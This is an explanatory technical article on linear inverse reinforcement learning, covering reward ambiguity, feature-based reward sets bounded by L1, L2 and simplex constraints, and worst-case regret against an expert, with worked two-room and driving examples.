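# Linear inverse reinforcement learning: feature-based reward sets and worst-case regret

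## Markov decision processes, expert demonstrations and the unknown reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring from an agent's behaviour the reward it pursues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the set of rewards that fit a given behaviour and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Linear inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, called features. It is usually used to get a machine to perform a task about as well as a skilled person does when nobody can specify exactly what good performance is.

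The expert is the agent that demonstrates the task, and it may be good at the task without being perfect. The learner, called the apprentice in older papers, computes its own behaviour from the demonstrations.

### States, actions and occupancy

The standard model of the expert's situation is the finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model also includes a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

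A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it.

Consider two rooms, left and right, and two actions, "go left" and "go right". From either room, each action puts the agent in the named room at the next step. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the policy be "always go right". An agent that starts in the right room stays there, and its discounted visits to that room add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that starts in the left room visits it once, with weight 1, and then moves to the right room, where its discounted visits add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

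These numbers are occupancy frequencies. The occupancy frequency u(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it visits state s and takes action a there. Over all pairs the frequencies sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example whatever the policy. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, call u the occupancy measure and use a simple identity:

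return = Σ u(s, a) r(s, a) = uᵀr.

The proof regroups the terms of a sum. The return is the sum of discounted rewards over time steps. When the terms are grouped by state-action pair instead, each pair contributes its reward times the discounted number of visits to it. For example, if the right room gives a reward of 1 per visit and the left room gives none, the policy "always go right" has a return of 9 from a start on the left and 10 from a start on the right.

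The vector u depends on the policy and the environment's dynamics but not on anyone's preferences, which r represents. A learner that does not know r can therefore still compute u for any policy it is considering.

### Learning from a driver

In the inverse problem, the learner knows the whole decision process except the reward, and it also has trajectories, which record the states the expert passed through and, usually, the actions the expert took. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as finding the reward that best explains these trajectories, or that best explains the expert's policy if the learner has the full policy. The assumption that the learner knows the transition probabilities is reasonable for a simulator or a well-understood machine, but much less so for a crowded street.

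In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use highway driving to argue for learning a reward rather than simply copying actions. A driver balances a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the curb and pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights for these considerations; showing someone how to drive is far easier. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

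Most earlier methods used demonstrations to fit a direct map from states to actions. One exception had a robot arm follow a demonstrated trajectory and penalised it for straying. This works when the task is to follow a particular trajectory. Highway traffic is different each time, so a learner that retraces the expert's path will eventually steer into a car that was not there during the demonstration. A learner that knows the reward can take the car into account when planning. Arora and Doshi extend the point to changes in the environment itself, where slightly noisier transitions can make a learned policy useless but leave the reward as valid as before.

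Abbeel and Ng also compared their algorithm, which computes policies from estimated rewards, with a learner that mimicked the expert. They used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks, a few of which had positive rewards. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The mimic repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and acted at random elsewhere. Their algorithm needed far fewer trajectories to approach the expert's performance. The setup favored it, since the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features it used, and it did not have to learn the transition probabilities from the demonstrations. But it also had an advantage because it only had to estimate 64 weights to specify the reward in all 16,384 cells, while the mimic had to see the expert in a state before it could act sensibly there.

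All this supposes that the learner can get hold of the right reward, or one near enough.

### The condition for optimality

Suppose for now that the expert is optimal: no policy has a higher return under the expert's own reward. Which rewards are then possible? Ng and Russell answered this with a set of linear inequalities. In the simplest version the reward depends on the state alone, so that it is a vector R with one entry per state, and the expert takes the same action, a1, everywhere. The second restriction costs nothing, because one can relabel the actions in each state so that the expert's choice always bears the name a1. Write P_a for the matrix whose row i holds the probabilities of the next state after action a in state i. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

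(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where the inequality applies to each entry separately.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition as follows. Let V be the vector of the expert's returns from each starting state. The return from a state is the reward there plus the discounted return from wherever the expert goes next, so V = R + γP_a1V. Solving for V gives (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R, the last two factors in the condition. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1.

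Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand the middle factor as the series I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …. The t-th power of P_a1 gives the chance of being in each state after t steps, so row i of the sum holds the expert's discounted occupancy frequencies from a start in state i. For the two rooms, with the left room first, the rows are (1, 9) and (0, 10), the same figures as before.

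That leaves P_a1 − P_a. Row i of this matrix is the change in next-state probabilities when the agent takes a1 instead of a in state i. Multiplying the matrix by V gives how much higher the expected value of the next state is if the agent follows the expert than if it deviates once and then returns to the expert's policy. The condition requires that no such single deviation does better in any state. By Bellman's principle of optimality, a policy is optimal when no one-step change improves on it in any state, so no longer or more complex deviation does better either. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same condition without the relabelling, replacing P_a1 with a matrix built from the expert's chosen action in each state.

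In the two-room example, each row of P_a1 − P_a is (−1, 1), and its product with the table of visits is again (−1, 1), so the condition simplifies to R(right) ≥ R(left). From watching an expert who always goes right, we can therefore infer only that the right room is at least as good as the left, not how much better it is or whether either room is good.

### Zero reward and other solutions that fit

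The reward R = 0 satisfies the condition in every decision process and for every expert, because it makes every entry on the left side of the inequality 0. Every policy is optimal under this reward, including the expert's. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this difficulty.

Excluding the zero vector does not help much, because a constant reward, the same in every state, also satisfies the condition. Each row of a transition matrix sums to 1, so a constant reward gives the expert the same return from every state, and multiplying that vector of returns by P_a1 − P_a gives zero. Positive multiples and sums of solutions are also solutions, so the solutions form a cone with its tip at zero.

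Sometimes the cone contains almost no useful rewards. For example, an expert might move between two rooms at every step, although it could stay put. Moving from left to right is optimal only if the right room's return is at least as high as the left's, and moving back is optimal only if the reverse is true. The two returns must therefore be equal, and so must the rewards. Komanduru and Honorio describe a class of problems in which no reward other than zero makes the expert optimal. This is slightly too strong, since constant rewards always do, but the practical consequence is the same.

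A reward that can depend on the action as well as the state can account for the restless expert by assigning 1 to each change of room. It can also account for any other expert who has a fixed action in each state, because that expert is optimal under a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. More freedom in the reward therefore makes the ambiguity worse.

### Picking one reward by linear programming

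The first remedy of Ng and Russell was to choose, among all the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. As later papers restate it, the program is to maximise

Σᵢ min over a ≠ a1 of [(P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the optimality condition and to |R(i)| ≤ R_max in every state, where P_a(i) is row i of P_a. For each state the minimum picks out the best alternative to the expert's action and measures how far it falls short. The program adds up these gaps and subtracts λ times the L1 norm of the reward, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, on the view that simple explanations are better. The bound R_max has to be there because doubling R doubles both the gaps and the penalty, so that without it the maximum could be infinite. Minima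 and absolute values are not linear, but a standard trick replaces each of them with an extra variable and a few linear constraints, and an ordinary solver does the rest.

In the two-room example, each room contributes a gap of R(right) − R(left), so the objective is 2(R(right) − R(left)) − λ(|R(left)| + |R(right)|). For λ below 2, the solution is R_max on the right and −R_max on the left. For λ above 2, it is the degenerate reward, zero in both rooms. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has such a threshold and advise setting λ just below it to get the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere.

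Given the expert's complete optimal policy on a 16 by 16 grid, Zhu and colleagues recovered a reward whose cosine similarity to the true one was 0.85 (1 would mean the same direction, and a random reward would score about 0). The best actions under the two rewards agreed in 94% of the states. The constraints make the expert's action one of the best in every state, so the other 6% are presumably ties. This is a respectable result for a computation of under two seconds, but it comes from a single small grid. Zhu and colleagues warn that the program is likely to return a zero reward when the expert pursues one subgoal after another and the recorded actions therefore conflict.

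Komanduru and Honorio require every gap to be at least 1, which excludes the zero reward, and then look for the reward with the smallest L1 norm. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version that also sets a target gap of 1 but penalizes shortfalls instead of forbidding them.

None of these devices adds information about the true reward. In the two-room example, the program assigns the rooms rewards of equal size and opposite sign, but the expert's behaviour is not evidence for this. The true rewards might be 0 and 1, or 99 and 100. The program's numbers come from the margin, penalty and bound that the analyst chose. This is a serious defect for someone who wants to know what the expert values, such as a psychologist or biologist.

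### A policy for every reward still possible

Someone who wants the task done may not need to recover the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng changed the goal of the inverse problem to finding a policy whose return is close to the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward. They proved that their algorithm finds such a policy, even though it may never recover the reward. They also dropped the assumption that the expert is optimal and required only that the expert be trying to maximize the reward. Syed and colleagues state the goal as a return at least as high as the expert's.

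The learner does not know the true reward, so such a claim has to hold for every reward that might be the true one. If u_E is the expert's occupancy frequency and u the learner's, the identity return = uᵀr implies that the learner falls short of the expert by (u_E − u)ᵀr. The worst case is the largest value of this shortfall over all candidate rewards r. In the two rooms, a learner that always goes right has u = u_E, so it does not need to know which rewards are correct. Its shortfall is zero whether they are 0 and 1, 99 and 100, or even 1 and 0, in which case the expert and the learner do equally badly.

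In a large problem, the learner cannot copy the expert exactly, because a handful of trajectories leaves most states unvisited. If the reward could be any function, even a small difference in behaviour could lose the learner an unlimited amount of reward. Linear methods therefore limit the candidate rewards to weighted sums of a few features, with bounds on the weights. The learner then looks for the policy whose largest shortfall across these candidates is smallest.

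## Rewards as weighted sums of features, with weights in an L1-ball

A feature assigns a known number to each state-action pair. In a driving problem, one feature might be the car's speed, and a second might be 1 when the car touches another car and 0 otherwise. An analyst supplies the features, so only their weights are unknown.

With k features, the feature matrix Φ has one row for each state-action pair and one column for each feature. A weight vector w has k entries and turns the features into a reward:

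r = Φw, or r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a).

Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, define the reward set as

{Φw : ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1},

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The weight vectors that satisfy this bound form the L1-ball. For two features it is a square standing on one of its corners. Before the learner sees any demonstration, Φ and this bound are all that it assumes about the expert's preferences.

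### Feature expectations

Putting r = Φw into the identity return = uᵀr gives

return = uᵀΦw = (Φᵀu)ᵀw = μᵀw, where μ = Φᵀu.

The vector μ holds the policy's feature expectations. Its i-th entry is Σ u(s, a)φ_i(s, a), the expected discounted sum of feature i under the policy. Abbeel and Ng derive the same formula by writing the return as an expected discounted sum of w·φ over time and taking w outside the expectation.

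For the two rooms, let the first feature be 1 in the left room and the second be 1 in the right room. An expert who starts on the left and always goes right has μ_E = (1, 9). A learner that stays on the left for one extra step before going right has μ = (1.9, 8.1). Under the weights (0, 1), the expert's return is 9 and the learner's is 8.1.

The k numbers in μ therefore determine a policy's return under every reward in the set, so two policies with the same μ have the same return under each of these rewards, even if they never take the same action in the same state. There can be far fewer feature expectations than occupancy frequencies. In Abbeel and Ng's experiment, a 128 by 128 grid with four actions has 65,536 occupancy frequencies but only 64 feature expectations. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that a handful of demonstrations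 cannot give accurate estimates of the expert's occupancy frequencies. They estimate the feature expectations instead, by adding up the discounted features along each demonstrated trajectory and averaging over trajectories.

### From one feature to one per state-action pair

The more features there are, the less the learner assumes about the reward. With a single feature, the reward is w₁φ₁ with w₁ between −1 and 1, so the learner knows the reward up to scale and sign. Unless w₁ is zero, the best policy collects either as much of the feature as possible or as little as possible. If the learner also knows the sign, it has nothing left to infer, and Syed and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process.

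At the other extreme, Φ is the identity matrix. Each state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, and μ is the occupancy frequency u. Syed and colleagues say that the learner then knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others. It also cannot generalise, because a reward for braking in one traffic situation has no bearing on the reward for braking in a nearly identical one.

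Useful problems lie between these extremes. The grid experiment uses 64 features, one per block of cells, which assumes that all cells in a block have the same reward. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* describes a driving simulator with only three features: contact with other cars, leaving the road, and speed.

A reward that is linear in its features can still be nonlinear in the state. Suppose a driver likes to keep a gap of about two car lengths, so that the reward first rises with the gap and then falls. A single weight on the gap cannot express this, but weights on three features can: one for gaps under one length, one for gaps of one to three lengths, and one for longer gaps. Brown and colleagues treat linear rewards as no real loss of generality, since a feature can be any nonlinear function of the state and an algorithm can learn it from raw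 observations. This is true if the analyst can add features without limit. A short, fixed list of features does restrict the possible rewards, because no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature.

Recent papers still assume linear rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them standard in both reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves its statistical guarantees for linear rewards with a bound on the norm of the weights, and allows the features to be hand-designed or to be representations from a pretrained model. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends linearity partly because people can interpret the weights, and partly because the convex geometry it uses to narrow them down only makes sense for linear rewards. The interpretability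 argument applies to hand-designed features, but a weight on a single output of a neural network explains very little.

### Why the weights need a bound

Positive multiples of a reward have the same optimal policies, so the learner can fix the scale. Doko and colleagues give this as the reason for normalising the weight vector w.

The learner's shortfall against the expert, (μ_E − μ)ᵀw, depends on the scale of w and is 10 times larger for 10w than for w. In the two rooms, the dawdling learner has μ_E − μ = (−0.9, 0.9), so it loses 0.9 if the rewards are 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and 900 if they are 0 and 1,000. A learner that never leaves the left room has μ = (10, 0) and loses 9 or 9,000. If w may be any vector, every learner that doesn't match μ_E exactly has an infinite worst case, so a short delay counts as badly as a complete failure to do the task. If w must lie in the L1-ball,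 the worst cases are 0.9 and 9, and the dawdling learner ranks above the one that never leaves.

Demonstrations do not necessarily exclude extreme rewards, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show with a small example in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. An expert chooses the first of three actions in a start state, and the learner must then act in a second environment with different transitions. Lazzati and Metelli consider only rewards under which the expert was optimal in the first environment, and measure the learner's loss against the best policy in the second.

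Suppose the learner copies the expert and takes the first action. One reward that fits the demonstration is zero for all three actions in the start state and c everywhere else, since it makes every policy optimal in the expert's environment. Under this reward, the learner loses γc/(1 − γ) in the new environment. If the learner takes the second action instead, another reward that fits the demonstration gives c for the first action and in one later state, and zero elsewhere. The learner then loses c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the losses are 9c and 10c, and c can be arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli extend the argument to the third action and to policies that randomise. Every policy therefore has an infinite worst-case loss, so the problem gives no basis for choosing between policies.

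Adding a constant c to the reward, unlike rescaling it, leaves the difference between the expert's and the learner's returns unchanged, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to both. A feature that equals 1 everywhere is therefore useless in this method, since weight placed on it contributes nothing to the learner's shortfall.

### The L1-ball, the L2-ball and the simplex

The weights need a bound, and three are common. The L1-ball requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1. The L2-ball requires their squares to sum to at most 1. The simplex requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so it suits an analyst who knows whether each feature raises or lowers the reward.

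Abbeel and Ng chose their bound to keep the rewards themselves small. If all features lie between 0 and 1 and ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, then no reward can exceed 1 in absolute value, because

|r(s, a)| ≤ |w₁|φ₁(s, a) + … + |w_k|φ_k(s, a) ≤ |w₁| + … + |w_k| ≤ 1.

The L2-ball allows larger rewards. If each of the k features has weight 1/√k, the squared weights sum to 1. Where all features equal 1, the reward is then k/√k = √k, or 8 for 64 features. Rewards this large are possible only if several features can be large at once. In the grid experiment, exactly one of the 64 features is 1 in any cell, so even the L2-ball keeps the rewards between −1 and 1.

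The shapes of the sets matter more than their sizes. Suppose μ_E − μ = (3, −4), so the learner collects 3 less of the first feature than the expert and 4 more of the second. The table gives the weights in each set under which this learner does worst.

| Set | Condition on w | Corners | Rewards when features lie in [0, 1] | Worst weights | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-ball | ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | 2k | −1 to 1 | (0, −1) | 4 |
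| L2-ball | ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | none | −√k to √k | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
| Simplex | w ≥ 0, entries sum to 1 | k | 0 to 1 | (1, 0) | 3 |

The shortfall is linear in w, and a linear function on a set with flat sides, such as the L1-ball, reaches its maximum at a corner. The ball's corners are the vectors ±e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each corner gives a reward that depends on one feature alone, such as a reward only for speed or only for slowness. The worst-case reward therefore puts all its weight on the feature where the learner and expert differ most, with the sign that favors the expert.

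The L2-ball has no corners, and Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) show in *Online Apprenticeship Learning* that its worst-case weights point in the same direction as the gap between the two vectors of feature expectations. Each feature's weight is therefore proportional to its mismatch, and the shortfall is the Euclidean distance between the vectors. For the simplex, *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) shows the corresponding result for costs, where the worst case is the largest excess cost on any single feature. In the table, the learner's surplus of 4 on the second feature does not count against it under the simplex, because no reward in that set gives the feature a negative weight.

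Every point of the L1-ball is a weighted average of its corners, so a policy that loses at most 4 at each corner loses at most 4 everywhere in the ball. No real driver has preferences like those at the corners, but the bound still covers the driver's actual preferences, provided they lie in the ball.

The small number of corners also makes a harder version of the problem tractable. Doko and colleagues let the expert's policy be uncertain as well as the weights, and look for the worst combination of the two. For a fixed learner, the loss under the worst expert is then a convex function of w, so its maximum again lies at a corner. With 64 features the L1-ball has 128 corners, and an algorithm can try them all. A cube, in which every weight ranges independently from −1 to 1, has 2⁶⁴ corners, or about 18 quintillion. Doko and colleagues add that the problem is NP-hard for other popular norms,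 meaning that no efficient general method is known, and so regard the L1 norm as crucial. If the learner has a single estimate of μ_E, however, the L2-ball is also computationally tractable, and the choice between the two sets has to be made on other grounds.

The weights w and 10w lead to the same optimal policies, so one length per direction is enough, but this does not determine which length to use. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both lie on the edge of the L1-ball. On the edge of the L2-ball, (1, 0) is unchanged, while the evenly mixed weights grow to (0.71, 0.71). Using the L2-ball instead therefore gives mixed preferences more influence on the worst case, relative to single-feature ones, without any new information about the expert. Lazzati and Metelli similarly object that it is unclear what bias the cube introduces compared with some other bounded set.

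### Turning the simplex into the L1-ball

Syed and Schapire used the simplex, with features between −1 and 1, and showed how to get from it to the L1-ball. If the original features are f₁, …, f_k, the new list is

f₁, …, f_k, −f₁, …, −f_k, 0.

A weighted average of the features on this list has non-negative weights that sum to 1, with a_i on f_i, b_i on −f_i, and c on the zero feature. The resulting reward is the sum of (a_i − b_i)f_i, so the original features have weights w_i = a_i − b_i. Since |a_i − b_i| ≤ a_i + b_i, it follows that ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 − c ≤ 1.

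The construction also works in reverse, so the two sets of rewards are the same. For example, w = (0.5, −0.2) corresponds to putting 0.5 on f₁, 0.2 on −f₂, and the remaining 0.3 on the zero feature.

The zero feature is convenient but not necessary, since the leftover 0.3 could instead be split evenly between f₁ and −f₁, where it cancels. Syed and colleagues omit the zero feature in their later version and add only the negative of each feature, which at most doubles the list.

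Doubling the list takes little extra computation, but it discards knowledge about which feature values are better. Under the simplex, if every feature is at least as high in one situation as in another, so is the reward. In Syed and Schapire's simulator, the features for contact and for leaving the road drop from ½ to 0 when those events happen, and the speed feature takes the values ½, ¾ and 1. Using the simplex with these features therefore builds in the assumption that crashing is bad and speed is good. One of their experts drove slowly and tried to hit things, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. An algorithm by Abbeel and Ng that matches feature expectations reproduced those figures exactly. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, using the simplex, drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. A second expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions,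 with 1.1 per second, while the simplex learner drove equally fast with 0.5.

These improvements came from the signs that Syed and Schapire built into the features, not from the demonstrations. With the L1-ball, a learner that watches someone ram other cars must allow that ramming may be rewarded. The ball also contains the zero reward, so the worst-case shortfall cannot fall below zero, however well the learner drives. Syed and Schapire note that doubling the features makes their algorithm mimic the expert, as Abbeel and Ng's does.

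They advise including the negated version of a feature only when its direction is in doubt. A car's designer could then fix the sign for collisions and leave it open for the middle lane. A wrong sign would exclude the true reward from the set, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Brown and colleagues list the need to know the signs among the limiting assumptions of LPAL, the linear-programming method of Syed and colleagues. In their own experiments, they replaced LPAL's simplex with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 because they wanted to learn from the demonstrations which features were good.

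### Two bounds in one paper

Abbeel and Ng use both the L1-ball and the L2-ball. They assume that the true weights satisfy ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, and their theorems rest on this assumption, but their algorithm searches over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Syed and Schapire are therefore right to attribute the L1-ball to them, as are Shani and colleagues in attributing the L2-ball.

The guarantee holds despite the mismatch. For any vector w, ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁, so the L1-ball lies inside the L2-ball, and a bound that holds throughout the L2-ball also applies to the L1-ball. If the Euclidean distance between μ and μ_E is at most ε, the learner's return is therefore within ε of the expert's for every reward that Abbeel and Ng consider possible.

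However, with the L2 bound, the learner also prepares for rewards that the L1 assumption excludes, such as the weights (0.6, −0.8) in the table, whose absolute values sum to 1.4. Each search for weights also needs a quadratic program instead of a linear one, because the L2 bound is quadratic.

When sampling possible rewards, Brown and colleagues instead scale each weight vector so that ‖w‖₂ = 1. This excludes the zero reward, which is uninformative because it fits every demonstration.

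### The hidden choice of units

All of these bounds add up weights on different features, so they depend on the units in which the analyst recorded the features. Suppose a self-driving car has two features: its distance from the lane's centre, in metres, and an indicator for driving too slowly. The learner is choosing between policy A, which differs from the expert by 0.3 on the first feature and 2 on the second, and policy B, which differs by 0.1 and 5. Under the L1-ball, the worst-case regret equals the largest mismatch, which is 2 for A and 5 for B, so the learner picks A.

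If we record the distance in centimetres instead, the mismatches become 30 and 2 for A, and 10 and 5 for B. The worst cases are then 30 for A and 10 for B, so the learner picks B, even though the road, the car and the expert have not changed.

A weight of 1 per centimetre is a weight of 100 per metre, so changing the unit from metres to centimetres adds rewards to the ball that penalise drifting 100 times as heavily as any reward in the old set. That feature's contribution to the worst case rises by the same factor. Changing from centimetres to metres does the opposite, and may leave the true reward outside the set. The guarantee then weakens in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of the true weights. If that sum is 50, the learner can lose up to 50 times the worst case computed for the ball.

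Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, turn this into an objection to Abbeel and Ng. They consider two features with equal true weights, and a learner that matches the expert on the second feature but falls short by ε on the first, where the expert's own total is zero. If the true scales of the features are λ₁ and λ₂, the ratio of the learner's return to the expert's is

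1 − (λ₁/λ₂)(ε/μ_E,₂).

Let ε = 0.01 and μ_E,₂ = 1. With equal scales, the learner's return is 99% of the expert's. It falls to zero if the first feature's true scale is 100 times the second's, and to −9 times the expert's return if the ratio is 1,000. Neu and Szepesvári conclude that the guarantee holds only if the algorithm's scaling of the features matches the true scaling.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not contradict Abbeel and Ng's theorem, which guarantees a small absolute loss only for weights inside the ball and does not bound ratios. The example shows how much this guarantee depends on the weights being inside the ball. In Neu and Szepesvári's own sailing problem, the true weight on sailing into the wind is −100,000, and the other five weights lie between −1 and −4. Fitting this reward into the L1-ball means dividing it by 100,013. A learner with a worst-case shortfall of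 only 0.01 on the rescaled reward could then be losing about 1,000 in the original units.

They also tested the effect of changing the features on a 10-by-10 grid with five features. They multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix, which mixes and rescales them but leaves the true reward a weighted sum of the new features. The average error of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm rose from 0.047 to 0.070, while the error of a gradient method designed to be insensitive to such changes stayed near zero. The rise is small compared with the deviation of the results, which was 0.148 with the original features. The comparison also favours the gradient method because that method directly minimises the error measure, the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities.

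Abbeel and Ng require features to lie between 0 and 1, which removes the units but still leaves the analyst to choose a scale. If the analyst divides the distance from the lane's centre by its largest possible value, it matters whether that value is 2 metres or 20. In Syed and Schapire's simulator, each of the three features happens to span ½. At the corners of the set, one step in contact with another car therefore lowers the reward by as much as one step at the lowest speed instead of the highest. Syed and Schapire may not have meant to equate the two, but a learner that minimises its worst case has no other basis for comparing them.

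## Worst-case regret relative to the expert

Once the analyst has fixed the features and the set W, the learner faces an optimisation problem:

min over policies π of max over w ∈ W of w·(μ_E − μ).

The product w·(μ_E − μ) is the learner's regret relative to the expert under the reward Φw. The inner maximum finds the reward that makes this regret largest for a given policy, and the outer minimum picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

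Planning for an average reward would require a probability for each reward, but the learner has only a set of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) therefore plan for the worst case in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They interpret several imitation algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's, as ways of solving the same worst-case problem.

Syed and Schapire treat minimizing worst-case regret as a zero-sum game. The learner picks a policy, an adversary picks the reward weights, and the adversary gains what the learner loses relative to the expert. The adversary is a device for making the guarantee cover every reward in the set. The payoff matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy, which fixes one action per state. Each entry is the amount of that feature the policy collects minus the amount the expert collects. With 100 states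 and four actions, the matrix has 4¹⁰⁰ columns, or about 10⁶⁰, so practical algorithms avoid constructing it explicitly.

The learner may also mix policies by drawing one at random at the start and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its components' feature expectations.

### The largest mismatch in any one feature

Write d for the mismatch μ_E − μ. For any w in the L1-ball,

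w·d ≤ |w₁||d₁| + … + |w_k||d_k| ≤ (|w₁| + … + |w_k|) · maxᵢ |dᵢ| ≤ maxᵢ |dᵢ|.

The adversary reaches this bound at the corner of the ball that belongs to the largest mismatch. Over the L1-ball, the learner's problem is therefore

min over π of ‖μ_E − μ‖∞,

where ‖d‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of d. Doko and colleagues obtain the same formula from a general rule. Every norm has a dual norm, defined as the largest value of w·d over all w whose original norm is at most 1. The dual of the L1 norm is the L∞ norm, and the L2 norm is its own dual. If W were a cube, with each weight between −1 and 1, the worst case would be the sum of all the mismatches.

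The game is now to find, among the feature expectations that some policy can achieve, those nearest to the expert's. The choice of distance affects how learners compare. A learner that is off by 1 on all 64 features has the same worst-case regret over the L1-ball as a learner that is off by 1 on a single feature, but 64 times as much over the cube.

Over the simplex, the worst-case regret is maxᵢ (μ_E,ᵢ − μᵢ). There is no absolute value because the learner is penalized only for having less of a feature than the expert, so the worst case can be negative.

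### Why the L1-ball rules out a guaranteed improvement

A set of weights is symmetric if it contains −w whenever it contains w. The L1-ball and L2-ball are symmetric, but the simplex is not.

Suppose W is symmetric and the learner's mismatch is d. The learner's regret is w·d under w and −w·d under −w. One of these is at least zero, so the worst-case regret cannot be negative. It is zero only if w·d = 0 for every w in W. If W is the L1-ball, it contains the unit vector eᵢ for each feature i. Since eᵢ·d = dᵢ, zero worst-case regret then requires every dᵢ to be zero, so μ = μ_E.

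If a policy outperforms the expert under one reward, it underperforms by the same amount under the reversed reward, which is also in the set. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. The learner can achieve this because the expert's own policy is among its options, and every policy that achieves it matches the expert on all features. If μ_E is replaced by an estimate from a few trajectories, an exact match may be impossible, and the minimum is then positive. When the signs of the reward weights are unknown, minimizing worst-case regret thus amounts to feature matching, the stated aim of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Syed and Schapire complain that such a learner is sure to do almost as well as the expert but can't do much better.

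Lazzati and Metelli define the loss in imitation as the absolute difference between the expert's return and the learner's. The absolute value doesn't change the worst case over a symmetric reward set, because the adversary can always flip the sign of the reward. Over the simplex, however, every improvement on the expert would count as an error.

### Three policies and a middling expert

Suppose there are two features and three policies, A, B and C, with feature expectations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3). The expert follows A half the time and B half the time, so μ_E = (2, 2). The learner may use any of the three or any mixture of them.

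| Learner's choice | μ | Worst case over the simplex | Worst case over the L1-ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | loses 2 | loses 2 |
| B | (0, 4) | loses 2 | loses 2 |
| C | (3, 3) | gains 1 | loses 1 |
| A and B equally | (2, 2) | loses 0 | loses 0 |

For any weights in the simplex, C returns 3w₁ + 3w₂ = 3 and the expert returns 2, so C is better by exactly 1. No mixture can guarantee a larger improvement, because a policy's two feature expectations add up to at most 6 and so cannot both exceed the expert's by more than 1.

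Over the L1-ball, the adversary can choose the weights (−1, 0) against C, which gives the expert a return of −2 and C a return of −3. To avoid any possible loss, the learner has to match (2, 2), and only the equal mixture of A and B does that.

This caution forgoes C's extra return if both features are good, but the expert may have collected little of them because they are bad. Under the weights (−½, −½), the expert's return is −2, the highest possible, and C's is −3, the lowest. This expert is optimal only when the weights are equal and either zero or negative. An analyst who trusts the expert should therefore take the demonstrations as a warning against C, while one who trusts that both features are good should take them as evidence of a poor expert. The vector μ_E is not enough to determine which of them is right.

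### How much better than the expert: the value v*

Syed and Schapire state the objective as a maximum of the learner's advantage:

v* = max over π of min over w in the simplex of w·(μ − μ_E).

v* is the smallest worst-case regret with its sign reversed, and game theorists call it the value of the game. A policy that attains v* has a return at least v* above the expert's under every reward in the set. v* is never negative, because the learner can always use the expert's policy, and in the example it is 1. Syed and colleagues describe v* as a kind of insurance against bad experts.

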